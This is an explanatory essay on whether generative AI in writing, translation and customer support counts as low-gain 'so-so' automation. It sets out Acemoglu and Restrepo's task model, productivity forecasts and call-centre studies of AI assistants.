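# Generative AI in Writing, Translation and Customer Support: Productivity Gain or So-So Automation?

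## What the question means: automation, productivity and the demand for labor

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. The important kind for office work is the large language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and can then draft an article, translate a contract or answer a customer's complaint. Writers, translators and customer support agents do this work for a living, so they were among the first workers to use such software or compete with it.

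In *Automation and New Tasks*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) argue that a technology can raise productivity without raising the demand for workers. Many people assume that the two rise together, because a richer economy buys more of everything. But a machine can take over much of people's work while saving their employers very little, and then the economy gains too little to create new demand for the people whose work has gone. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so", and economists now ask whether generative AI is one of them.

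Automation means that a machine or program takes over a task that people used to do. Augmentation means that a tool makes workers better or faster while they keep their jobs and make the decisions. The same program can be used for either. A translator who asks a language model for three versions of a slogan and picks one is using it for augmentation, while a company that prints the model's version without consulting the translator has automated the task.

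### Three occupations that work with text

Writers and authors produce text for advertisements, websites, magazines, books and scripts. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*, they held 140,300 jobs in the United States in 2025, and 65 percent of them were self-employed. Those with an employer earned a median of $76,910 a year in May 2025. The median excludes the self-employed, who typically charge by the word, hour or project, or live on advances and royalties. Most full-time writers have a college degree and then learn the trade over a long time on the job.

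A language model can take over much of the middle of this work, such as writing first drafts, summaries and further variants of a product description. It is less able to take over the two ends, which are finding out something nobody has written down and agreeing with an editor or client on what the piece is for.

Translators convert written text from one language into another, and interpreters do the same with speech or sign language. American statistics combine the two occupations, although language models affect them quite differently. Translators and interpreters together held about 73,900 jobs in 2025, with median pay of $60,170, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. About 28 percent were self-employed, and the pay figure excludes them.

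Nearly all translators already use a translation memory, a database of sentences that they or their colleagues have translated before, which suggests the old version when a similar sentence comes up. Many also do post-editing, which means correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. The *Interpreters and Translators* entry in O*NET, the US government's occupational database, lists the job's tasks, and generative AI affects them unevenly. A model can translate a legal document or news report on its own, and it can help to proofread and revise. Discussing requirements with clients, settling fees and training other translators stay mostly with people.

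Support agents, whom official statistics call customer service representatives, answer questions, process orders and handle complaints. They work in nearly every industry, usually full time and for an hourly wage, and normally need only a high school diploma and a short period of training to start. The occupation is much larger than the other two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* lists about 2.7 million jobs and a median wage of $21.53 an hour in May 2025. A language model can suggest replies while the agent talks, write up the call afterwards, or handle the whole conversation itself. How much it can resolve alone depends partly on whether the employer lets it do things like issue refunds or waive rules.

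The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its forecast for writers from 4 percent growth between 2022 and 2032 to no growth through 2035, and it thinks AI will dampen demand. It projects a 5 percent decline in support agent jobs by 2035 as companies automate tasks. Its earlier forecast was also a 5 percent decline, a loss of 162,700 jobs over ten years from 2,982,900 in 2022. Employment seems to have fallen by more than that in three years, though headcounts don't distinguish the effect of AI from that of offshoring, self-service websites or a change in how agencies classify jobs. The bureau still forecasts 2 percent growth for interpreters and translators, but partly because of demand for sign language interpreters on video calls, so the forecast is a poor guide to the prospects of document translators.

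### How common AI use is

The best figures on AI use are for translators, probably because neural machine translation came into wide use around 2016, before chatbots did in 2022. In 2022, slightly more than 70 percent of translators in a European industry survey used machine translation, half of them only occasionally, according to Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022*. In a later survey by a Belgian professional federation, 85 percent of translators used AI themselves, as The Brussels Times reported in *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*. The survey had only 114 respondents, all members of the federation, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. AI use is more widespread among translation companies. The British trade body ATC (2026) interviewed firms with between a dozen and several hundred employees and found that almost all used AI, though how and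 how much varied widely.

Companies that buy translations appear to be adopting AI much more slowly than suppliers. A DeepL survey of businesses found that 35 percent still translated entirely by hand, 33 percent used older kinds of automation with human review, and 17 percent used what DeepL calls next-generation AI tools, according to TechIntelPro's *DeepL 2026 Language AI Report* (2026). DeepL sells translation software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that businesses are falling behind. Still, patchy use among buyers is consistent with near-universal use among suppliers, because a business that orders a translation from an agency may receive post-edited machine text without thinking of itself as a user of AI.

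For writers and support agents the evidence is thinner. The federal profiles of both occupations mention AI or automation as a factor in future employment but don't report what share of workers use it now. Employers and freelancers in both fields certainly use language models, but it is much less clear how many do and for how much of the work.

Even a precise percentage would answer only part of the question, because a survey that counts users treats a translator who checks one term a week the same as one who post-edits all day. Judging whether a technology raises or lowers the demand for labor requires knowing which tasks have moved from people to machines and how much cheaper the move has made them. Acemoglu and Restrepo built their model around those two quantities.

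### The task model

In the traditional economic model, capital and labor produce output, and new technology makes one or both of them more productive. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026) contrasts this with more recent research on which tasks production requires and who or what performs each one. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of making a shirt, which requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. A welding robot adds welding to the tasks that capital can do, rather than making human welders more productive, and the traditional model has no way to represent that change.

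In the model, the tasks lie along a line of length one from N−1 to N, and people have the greatest advantage over machines at N. A point I marks how far automation has reached. Capital, which includes software as well as machinery, performs every task up to I, and labor performs the rest. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that firms find it cheaper to use capital wherever capital can do the task, and that they adopt new tasks at once. These assumptions matter for language models, because a program that can write a passable press release moves I only if it costs less than labor and companies actually use it.

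Automation moves I to the right along the line, so that capital does a task that labor used to do. New tasks that people do better move N to the right, and because the line keeps its length, the most outdated task drops off the left end. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), NBER's summary of the paper, gives the internet as an example. The internet probably reduced the demand for corporate librarians, and it created work for web page designers and search engine optimizers.

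Acemoglu and Restrepo measure labor demand by the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labor, or wages times employment. Their accounting starts from an identity:

wage bill = value added × labor share

Value added is the value of producers' output minus what they paid for materials, and the labor share is the part of it that goes to workers. If value added is 100 and the labor share is 0.6, the wage bill, or the total paid to workers, is 60. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model can't be used to work out how a change in the wage bill splits into fewer jobs and lower pay, because that depends on how readily people leave an occupation and how wages are set, and the model leaves both out. The wage bill is a convenient measure for occupations with many freelancers, because a freelancer who gets fewer orders at lower rates has lost income even though no one has laid her off.

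Automation acts on both parts of the identity. It makes production cheaper, so output grows, and producers need more labor for the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. At the same time labor now performs a smaller portion of the line, so its share of value added falls. This is the displacement effect, and in the model it always works against labor:

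effect of automation on the wage bill = productivity effect + displacement effect

New tasks also raise output, and they widen the stretch of the line that belongs to people. The fall in the labor share becomes a rise, which the authors call the reinstatement effect:

effect of new tasks on the wage bill = productivity effect + reinstatement effect

Augmentation has a different effect from both. If a tool makes people more productive at tasks they already do, the point I stays where it is. In the simplest version of the model, the labor share does not change, so the wage bill grows in proportion to output. The effect on labor therefore depends heavily on whether a writer uses the AI or a client uses it in place of the writer.

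Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the framework to American data. They could not observe tasks directly, so they inferred changes in them from each industry's labor share. After allowing for changes in the relative price of labor and capital, they interpreted a fall in the share as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. On their estimates, displacement and reinstatement were about equal between 1947 and 1987, and the wage bill per head grew by 2.5 percent a year, as the NBER summary reports. From 1987 to 2017 it grew by 1.33 percent a year, and it has hardly grown since 2000. Displacement had become stronger and reinstatement weaker, while productivity growth had slowed to about 1.54 percent a year. The inference is indirect, and a labor share can fall for reasons unrelated to machines, such as companies gaining the power to charge higher prices. But substantial displacement combined with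 weak productivity growth is what one would expect if many of the machines were so-so.

### Why mediocre machines are the dangerous ones

In the model, automation doesn't make capital or labor better at any task. The gain comes entirely from giving a task to whichever performs it more cheaply. If a machine does for $9 what a person did for $10, society saves a dollar, and any extra output and demand for labor elsewhere must come from that dollar. The productivity effect is therefore proportional to the cost saving, but the displacement effect is not, because the worker loses the task whether the machine saves one dollar or nine.

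The paper's best-known claim, which follows from this, is that so-so automation, which displaces workers and lowers costs only a little, threatens wages more than the "brilliant" technologies people tend to fear. Acemoglu and Restrepo think brilliant technologies lower costs so much that demand for labor rises more in other tasks than it falls in the automated ones. Automated customer service is one of their examples of so-so automation.

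They write that the productivity gain will be modest, especially when the workers whom the machine replaces "were cheap to begin with" and the machine is only slightly better. The median hourly wage is $21.53 for a support agent, $28.93 for an interpreter or translator, and roughly $37 for an employed writer if one spreads the annual salary over 2,080 hours. A program that did an hour of each worker's job equally well and at the same price would save the most on the writer. On pay alone, then, support work looks like the most likely of the three to see so-so automation. But the price and quality of what the machine produces can easily outweigh the differences in pay.

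### How large a saving is large enough

Getting a number from the model requires the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how readily producers do more of one task and less of another when their relative cost changes. The easiest case is σ = 1, where producers spend a fixed share of their money on each task, whatever it costs. The labor share is then N − I, the length of the range of tasks that people do. Suppose also, for now, that the amounts of capital and labor in the economy are fixed.

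If machines take over a small share of all tasks, say 1 percent, and a person costs twice as much as a machine for the same standard of work, the money producers spend on those tasks now buys twice as much of them. Output in this version of the model is a geometric average of the tasks, so doubling 1 percent of them multiplies output by 2 to the power of 0.01, a gain of about 0.7 percent. More generally, this productivity effect raises the natural logarithm of output by the share of tasks taken over times the natural logarithm of the ratio of human cost to machine cost.

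The displacement effect takes one subtraction. With a labor share of 0.6, the slice reduces it to 0.59. Labor has lost one sixtieth of what it had, about 1.7 percent, which is the slice divided by the labor share. Putting the two together gives:

change in ln(wage bill) = slice × [ln(cost ratio) − 1/labor share]

In the example, the wage bill gains 0.7 percent and loses 1.7 percent, so it falls by 1 percent even though the machine halves the cost of the task. The wage bill rises only if ln(cost ratio) exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67, where the cost ratio is the person's cost divided by the machine's. The ratio must therefore exceed e^1.67, or about 5.3, so the machine has to do the task for less than about 19 percent of what the person cost.

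This threshold is only an illustration, calculated from the simplest form of the model. It depends on both σ and the labor share. At a labor share of 0.7 the required ratio is 4.2, a saving of 76 percent, and at 0.5 it is 7.4, a saving of 86 percent. The calculation suggests that a technology can save a lot of money by the standards of most businesses and still be so-so in the economists' sense.

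The phrase "to the same standard" is hard to apply in practice, especially to text. Suppose, with invented figures, that drafting a document takes $60 of a translator's time and that a model's draft costs a few cents. The cost ratio is several hundred if only drafting is counted, but about 3 if the model's draft also takes $20 more of the translator's time to correct than her own would have. The saving is then two thirds, which falls short of the threshold. If the client publishes the model's draft uncorrected and it is worse, the loss in quality should be counted too, though it is much harder to price.

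### When capital can grow

This result depends heavily on the assumption that capital is fixed. Automation makes capital useful for more tasks, so firms want more of it. If the supply is fixed, its owners can charge a higher return and collect much of the gain. Over a longer period, people can save and invest, and firms can build more machines and data centers. If they can do so without any rise in the return on capital, then in a competitive economy where capital and labor are the only two factors, the gain goes entirely to wages.

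In that case the log wage rises by the slice times ln(cost ratio), divided by the labor share. The result is positive whenever the cost ratio is above 1, so any automation that saves money raises wages in this model, even so-so automation. The displacement effect still lowers labor's share from 0.60 to 0.59, so output grows faster than pay.

| Cost ratio | Cost saving on the task | Output, capital fixed | Wage bill, capital fixed | Wage bill, capital free to grow |
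|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | +0.1% | −1.6% | +0.2% |
| 2 | 50% | +0.7% | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| 5.3 | 81% | +1.7% | 0 | +2.8% |
| 10 | 90% | +2.3% | +0.6% | +3.8% |

The table works out both cases for machines that take over 1 percent of tasks when the labor share is 0.6 and the number of workers stays the same. The actual effect is presumably between the last two columns, closer to the second-to-last in the early years and closer to the last later. The threshold of 5.3 is therefore best read as a short-run test. Someone who thinks investment responds quickly has good reason to worry less about so-so automation, at least about its effect on average wages.

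### Whose jobs, and which productivity

This version of the model describes only the average, with one kind of worker and one wage, and a displaced copywriter moves to another task without friction. Its wage bill covers the whole economy and doesn't show what happens to a single occupation. Acemoglu and Restrepo recall that reapers, tractors and combine harvesters displaced many farm workers over decades in which factories and offices were creating new work. An occupation can shrink under brilliant automation, or hold steady under so-so automation if customers want much more of what it makes. So employment among writers or translators doesn't show by itself whether AI is so-so or brilliant automation. The three occupations together account for fewer than one in fifty American jobs, so the national wage bill is unlikely to reveal what has happened in them either. The practical way to apply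 the test is to estimate the cost ratio for the tasks themselves.

People use the word "productivity" for at least three different things. Take an imaginary call center where 100 agents handle 10,000 calls a week. The company buys a chatbot that takes over half the calls, and 50 agents leave. Output per worker, the figure companies like to announce, doubles from 100 calls a week to 200. But if the chatbot's fee equals the wages of the 50 agents who left, the company saves no money. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including both capital and labor, doesn't change either. This is a pure case of so-so automation, even though output per worker has doubled.

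If the fee is half of those wages, the cost ratio for the automated calls is 2, and the company saves 50 percent on them and 25 percent on all its calls. The effect on total factor productivity across the economy is far smaller, because such calls are a small share of everything the economy produces. The same caution applies to experiments that time people at work. If writers finish a task in 40 percent less time with a language model, their output per hour on that task rises by two thirds, but their client's cost saving also depends on the price of the software, the time spent checking, and whether the text is as good as before.

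## The case that AI writing is so-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo called automated customer service so-so three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They reasoned that it had displaced human representatives but probably hadn't raised productivity much, because people generally considered it poor. They suspected that some uses of artificial intelligence were also so-so, where companies applied it to tasks that machines still did badly. Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, has since extended the argument to generative AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), he fears a future full of so-so AI tools more than one in which AI does everyone's job, because AI that powerful would at least make the economy far more productive.

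### Cheap workers and slightly better machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that so-so results depend on the wider labor market as well as on cheap workers and mediocre machines. Automation saves a lot of money and tends to raise demand for labor where workers are scarce and expensive, but it can lower that demand where they are cheap and abundant. They suggest this may be why automation seems to have served workers better in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is aging fast, than in the United States.

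Low-paid content writing, meaning the product descriptions and search-engine articles that websites buy by the hundred, seems to fit these conditions well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a website pays a freelancer $25 for an article. A model drafts the same article for a few cents, but an editor paid $40 an hour needs 25 minutes longer to check it than to check the freelancer's. Her extra time costs about $17, so the website saves about $8, or a third, and the cost ratio is 1.5. Models come closest to matching people in the kind of writing that clients pay least for. A magazine that pays $1,000 for a reported feature would save far more if a model could replace the reporter, but the feature is worth $1,000 because of interviews that the model can't do.

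Outsourced customer support is similar. Many companies have already moved this work to countries with lower wages, which limits how much a chatbot can save them. They must also pay to connect the chatbot to their systems and keep some agents for the conversations that go wrong. In a *Fortune* interview (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*), Acemoglu says more generally that such integration costs can cancel out the gain even when automation is widespread.

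The so-so argument fits routine translation less well, because many translators were correcting machine drafts long before language models arrived, so a language model often replaces an older program rather than a person. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a "deepening of automation", and in their model it displaces nobody and raises the demand for labor. The so-so argument therefore applies to translation work where clients have stopped paying a person or now pay for less of a person's time.

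All these examples depend on somebody checking the machine's work. If nobody does, calling the technology so-so requires showing that the text is much worse.

### From exposed tasks to 0.66 percent

Acemoglu estimated the economy-wide productivity gain from AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, circulated in 2024 and published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a growth accounting result which implies that if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly the share of those tasks in GDP times the average percentage saving on them. For example, if something that accounts for 5 percent of costs becomes 10 percent cheaper, total costs fall by 0.5 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lets visitors change his assumptions, lists the four inputs he used.

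He starts with exposure, the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and puts it at 20 percent of GDP. The figure comes from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, who rated how much of each task in American jobs a language model could handle.

Acemoglu assumes that companies will find it profitable to use AI for only 23 percent of exposed tasks within ten years, which leaves tasks that account for 4.6 percent of GDP. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* explains that the 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, software that interprets images. It is probably his weakest input for a question about text. A company often has to set up a vision system for one workplace and recover the cost from the few workers it replaces there, whereas thousands of companies can rent the same language model and start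 using it through a web browser.

Acemoglu uses 27 percent as the labor saving in those tasks. This is the midpoint between two early results, a 40 percent gain in an experiment on professional writing and a 14 percent gain among customer service agents. His estimate covers the whole economy, but the evidence on savings comes largely from writing and customer support.

Labor is only part of what a task costs. Its share in the exposed tasks is 53.5 percent, so a 27 percent saving on labor lowers the total cost by 14.4 percent. Multiplying all four inputs gives:

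20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

Acemoglu estimates that companies could profitably use AI in tasks worth $4.60 of every $100 the economy produces, and that they would save 66 cents on those tasks. This is the total gain after ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. His first draft put the ten-year gain at 0.71 percent, which a reader could easily mistake for an annual figure, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out. The economics blog considered a yearly gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible.

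Acemoglu thinks the ten-year number may be too high. The early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear right answer or measure of success. Many remaining tasks depend on context and have no such measure. When he allowed for this in the draft, the estimated productivity gain fell from 0.71 to less than 0.55 percent. GDP would rise by more, perhaps 1 to 1.5 percent, partly because companies invest more when production becomes cheaper. "That's better than zero," he told MIT, but he called it disappointing compared with the industry's promises.

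A 27 percent saving means that the machine costs 73 percent of what the person did, so the person cost about 1.4 times as much as the machine. In the short run, that ratio would have to exceed 5.3 for automation to raise the wage bill. At 1.4, each 1 percent of tasks that companies automate lowers the wage bill by about 1.4 percent until investment catches up.

However, the workers in both early studies kept their tasks and used AI as an assistant, which is augmentation rather than displacement. Acemoglu's number is therefore evidence of a small productivity effect, but not direct evidence of displacement. It supports the case for so-so automation only if companies will replace people with a tool that offers modest savings.

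### Why companies would buy a tool that saves little

One reason is that the US tax code, as Acemoglu and Restrepo note, subsidizes equipment through tax credits and fast write-offs, and taxes employment. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages, so an agent who earns $100 costs the company $107.65. A program that does the same work for $104 saves the company $3.65, even though it costs $4 more than the agent earned. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) describes a related bias in the corporate tax code, which treats spending on machinery more favorably than spending on training. The payroll tax argument is strongest for support agents, who are mostly employees, and much weaker for freelance writers and translators, whose clients don't pay payroll tax on their fees.

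Automation may also take customers' time. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu gives the examples of supermarket self-checkout, where shoppers do the cashier's work unpaid, and airline phone menus. If a menu saves an airline $1 a call but takes five more minutes from a caller who values her time at $20 an hour, she loses $1.67, so society is 67 cents worse off. Productivity statistics don't count her five minutes, so the change can even appear in them as progress. Readers similarly lose time, without compensation from the publisher, when they have to pick through a vague article or a clumsy manual.

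Managers can count salaries more easily than they can judge text. The saving from ten fewer support agents appears in the next quarter's accounts, while customers who leave after a bad answer do so gradually and rarely explain why. A manager under pressure to cut staff, whose competitors are all announcing chatbots, takes less personal risk by copying them than by waiting. This is a guess about motives, but Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame "excessive enthusiasm about automating everything" and mention Tesla's very costly attempt to automate its production.

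In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026), Acemoglu lists four reasons AI companies have to favor replacing workers. Large technology firms already make their money from software and advertising, and they dominate the market so thoroughly that newcomers with other ideas struggle to enter. Many of their leaders are ideologically attached to building superhuman machines and tend to underrate human skill. These reasons help explain which tools are for sale, but not why a call center would keep paying for a disappointing tool, so the argument from bad incentives is probably stronger for the first few years of adoption than for the long run.

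### The same formula with other inputs

Other economists have put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), Arnon did so for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, and estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

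Most of the difference comes from exposure, which Arnon puts at 40 percent of GDP, even though he and Acemoglu use the same ratings. These ratings sort tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Acemoglu counts only tasks where AI could do at least 90 percent of the work, while Arnon also counts those where it could do between 50 and 90 percent. The researchers who made the ratings gave this middle group a score of 0.5 for convenience. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half the work, which put the group just below his cutoff. Arnon's reading is closer to the original definitions, so his exposure figure seems better.

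He keeps the 23 percent from computer vision as a starting point but assumes the share of the economy that AI affects grows from just under 10 percent to about 15 percent over two decades. He also assumes labor savings rise from 25 to 40 percent as the technology improves. By his measure, AI could do about 76 percent of the work in office and administrative support, which includes customer service representatives, and 46 percent in arts and media, which includes writers and translators.

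The MIT Stone Center presents two other estimates alongside Acemoglu's. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) estimate ten times his figure. Anton Korinek and four co-authors (2026) give three scenarios, which run only to 2030. Korinek now leads research at Anthropic, according to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). Anthropic sells language models, so it has a stake in the answer.

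| Estimate | GDP exposed | Share of it where companies use AI | Saving on labor | Implied cost ratio | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 1.4 | 0.66% in ten years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, then rising | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 1.7 | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and others, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.7% by 2030 |
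| Korinek and others, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 1.6 | 3.1% by 2030 |
| Korinek and others, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 2.2 | 13.4% by 2030 |

The gains differ by a factor of twenty, but the cost ratios differ much less, and none comes near 5.3. The forecasters disagree mainly about how many tasks AI will reach. In the simple model, reaching more tasks increases the productivity and displacement effects by the same factor, so it can't turn so-so automation into brilliant automation. If companies used AI purely to replace people, even the extreme scenario, with its enormous gain in output, would lower the wage bill until investment caught up. This supports Acemoglu's case, and critics who concentrate on the 0.66 percent tend to miss it. But the ratios are averages over many occupations and include a lot of augmentation, so the ratio for a particular kind of text work could be much higher.

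### Old models and missing effects

The most obvious weakness of the 27 percent figure is that it comes from older models. The writing experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the customer service study covered an assistant that a company introduced in 2020 and 2021. Models have improved greatly since then. If better models raised the saving on labor to 60 percent and made AI profitable in 80 percent of exposed tasks, Acemoglu's formula would give 5.1 percent with his other two inputs unchanged.

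Better models matter even more for the cost ratio, because the main cost of machine text is usually the time people spend correcting it. If the editor of the $25 article needed only 5 extra minutes instead of 25, her time would cost $3.33 and the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 7.5, well past the threshold. Cheap labor limits how much a client can save in dollars, but it doesn't keep the ratio low once checking becomes quick.

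*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu uses his formula to estimate AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. Arnon acknowledges similar gaps in his own version, which ignores new products, new kinds of work and any boost to innovation, as well as losses in quality. The objection is fair for the economy as a whole. It has less force for an argument about copywriters, whose prospects don't depend much on whether AI speeds up research elsewhere, though new kinds of work in their own field would matter.

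### Where Acemoglu stands now

Digital Today reported in May 2026 that Acemoglu's view had changed little in two years, and that he cited the lack of clear effects on employment or layoffs in the research so far. In the June interview with Lichtenberg, he still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55 percent over a decade, with companies profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. In his July essay, he estimates that AI can entirely take over less than 5 percent of work within ten years, and he adds that the gains have yet to appear in productivity statistics.

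Their absence proves little, because even Arnon, whose forecast is more than twice as high, puts AI's contribution to productivity growth in 2025 at only 0.01 percentage points, which is too small to detect.

The July essay uses the history of speech recognition to explain the delay. In 1997 the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95 percent accurate, but consumers gained almost nothing from it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. Acemoglu sees the same shortage of good applications today. The comparison is a useful warning against judging a technology by its accuracy alone, but it seems to fit translation poorly, since almost all the companies the ATC interviewed already use AI.

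Acemoglu has become more willing to praise AI. In his posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, which the economist Gans (2026) collected in October, he writes that current models have "impressive capabilities" and agrees that AI is potentially transformative. He also describes the models as brittle and likely to malfunction more as people demand more of them. He told Lichtenberg that large gains are possible if machines do a task significantly more cheaply or better than people, but that such gains are harder to get than many assume. He objects to companies marketing AI agents as replacements for people, which he calls "a losing proposition" in a remark to *MIT Technology Review* that the MIT Stone Center reproduces. He wants developers to build agents that extend what workers can do.

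## The case that AI makes these workers more productive

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, measured the effect of giving a company's support agents an AI assistant meant to extend what they can do. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies are often happy when new information technology raises productivity by 1 or 2 percent, and he called the assistant's gains "huge numbers". The least skilled workers gained most, which he found fascinating because computers had helped skilled workers more for most of the past 30 years.

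The explanation is that AI can pass on know-how that people can't easily write down. A good support agent knows when to ask one more question before proposing a fix, and how to calm a customer without sounding patronizing. Older software couldn't reproduce this, because a programmer had to spell out every rule. But a company can train a language model on its best agents' conversations and offer its suggestions to the other agents. Beginners then see roughly what an expert might write and decide whether to send it. They have the most to learn, so they should gain the most, and the gap between them and the experts should narrow.

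### An assistant for 5,172 agents

The main evidence for this view comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which uses records of 3 million chats by 5,172 support agents. The agents worked for a Fortune 500 software company, either directly or through subcontractors, and most were in the Philippines. They answered questions from small American businesses about things like payroll, taxes and account access. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong.

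An AI company built the assistant on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. It trained the model further on past chats, labeled with details such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Only agents saw the assistant's suggested replies and links to technical documents. They could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 percent of them.

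The software company introduced the assistant mostly between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Every agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people could teach it, so members of the same team started at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues use difference-in-differences, which compares changes among agents who had the assistant with changes over the same period among agents who didn't.

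Before they received the assistant, agents resolved 1.97 issues an hour. A comparison that adjusts only for month and office puts the gain at 24 percent, but the agents who received the tool were already better than the rest. Comparing each agent with her own earlier record, and adjusting for her growing experience, reduces the gain to 0.30 issues an hour, or 15 percent. The gain appeared in the first month and lasted until the end of the data. The 2023 draft put the average gain at 14 percent, the figure Acemoglu used, and the gain for novices at 34 percent, and people still quote both numbers.

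The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, a fall of 8.5 percent, and agents handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction stayed the same, so on average quality didn't fall as agents got faster.

The main doubt about the 15 percent gain is that managers chose which agents got the assistant first and may have favored strong ones. The company had run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers had no records of its control group. They instead compared the pilot's treated agents with all the other agents who lacked the assistant, and found a similar gain. They also redid the analysis using the date when each agent's team first received the assistant, which an individual agent's talent should not affect. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 issues an hour, so favoritism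 probably doesn't explain the result. However, the subcontractors didn't consistently record whether problems were solved, so the 15 percent estimate covers only some of the agents.

### Beginners gain most

With AI assistance, less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 percent more issues an hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more, and agents with less than a month in the job resolved 0.7 more issues an hour. Agents with more than a year of experience didn't resolve any more than before. Neither did the most skilled fifth, whose resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

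Weak performers often improve on their own after a bad month, which can make a useless tool look as if it helped them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by plotting the raw results before and after agents got the AI assistant. Agents at every skill level improved, and the best didn't slip back, as they would have if luck had put them in the top group.

New agents resolved about 1.8 issues an hour when they started. Without the assistant, they took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. With it, they reached 2.5 after two months and passed 3 after five. By several measures, agents with two months of experience and the assistant did at least as well as agents with more than six months of experience and no assistant. This faster learning matters in an industry where, by one estimate, 60 percent of agents leave each year and each departure costs an American company between $10,000 and $20,000.

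Some customer support agents seem to have learned from the AI assistant rather than just copying its suggestions. When it broke down for minutes or hours, agents who had used it for three months still worked faster than they had before they first received it, while those who had used it for only a month worked little faster. The improvement during outages appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, which fits the idea that they had learned from trying them and seeing how customers responded.

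The outage test is the weakest part of the study, though. Chats were 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages but only 10 to 15 percent shorter when the assistant was working, and it would be odd for agents to work faster without the tool. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the authors concede that agents may have handled different kinds of problems during them.

The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the most common questions. Even a novice can reset a password, but she may never have seen a question about garnishing an employee's wages for child support, which the assistant has probably learned to answer from other agents. Among equally common problems, the assistant saved more time on those the agent had seen less often. This is good evidence that it passes know-how between workers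 rather than just speeding up typing.

The assistant also changed how agents wrote. Their English became clearer and more like a native speaker's, as scored from 1 to 5 by another language model, with larger gains in the Philippines than in the United States. Most scores were already above 4, so there was limited room to improve. The messages of the weakest and strongest agents also became more alike, with their similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. Most of this convergence seems to have come from weaker agents changing their style.

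Customers' messages became friendlier, improving by 0.18 on a scale of tone from −1 to 1, or about half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by nearly a quarter from about 6 percent of chats. Agents also quit less often. Among those with less than six months in the job, attrition was about 10 percentage points lower than the usual 25 percent. The attrition comparison is less reliable than the productivity one, because an agent leaves only once and so has no earlier record to compare with. Managers may also have preferred to give the assistant to people they expected to stay.

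### Four call centers, four different gains

Researchers have since studied AI assistance in several other call centers. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Zhang and Narayandas in which agents received suggested replies. It covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Agents replied 22 percent faster and wrote with more empathy, and the researchers calculated that the suggestions were worth nearly five months of experience. But the agents also sent more messages, so the gain in speed doesn't mean an equal gain in customers served. When customers complained repeatedly about a problem such as late deliveries, their mood barely improved, because no reply could fix the problem. Customers who had just dealt with a failed chatbot also suspected that an agent who answered very quickly was another bot.

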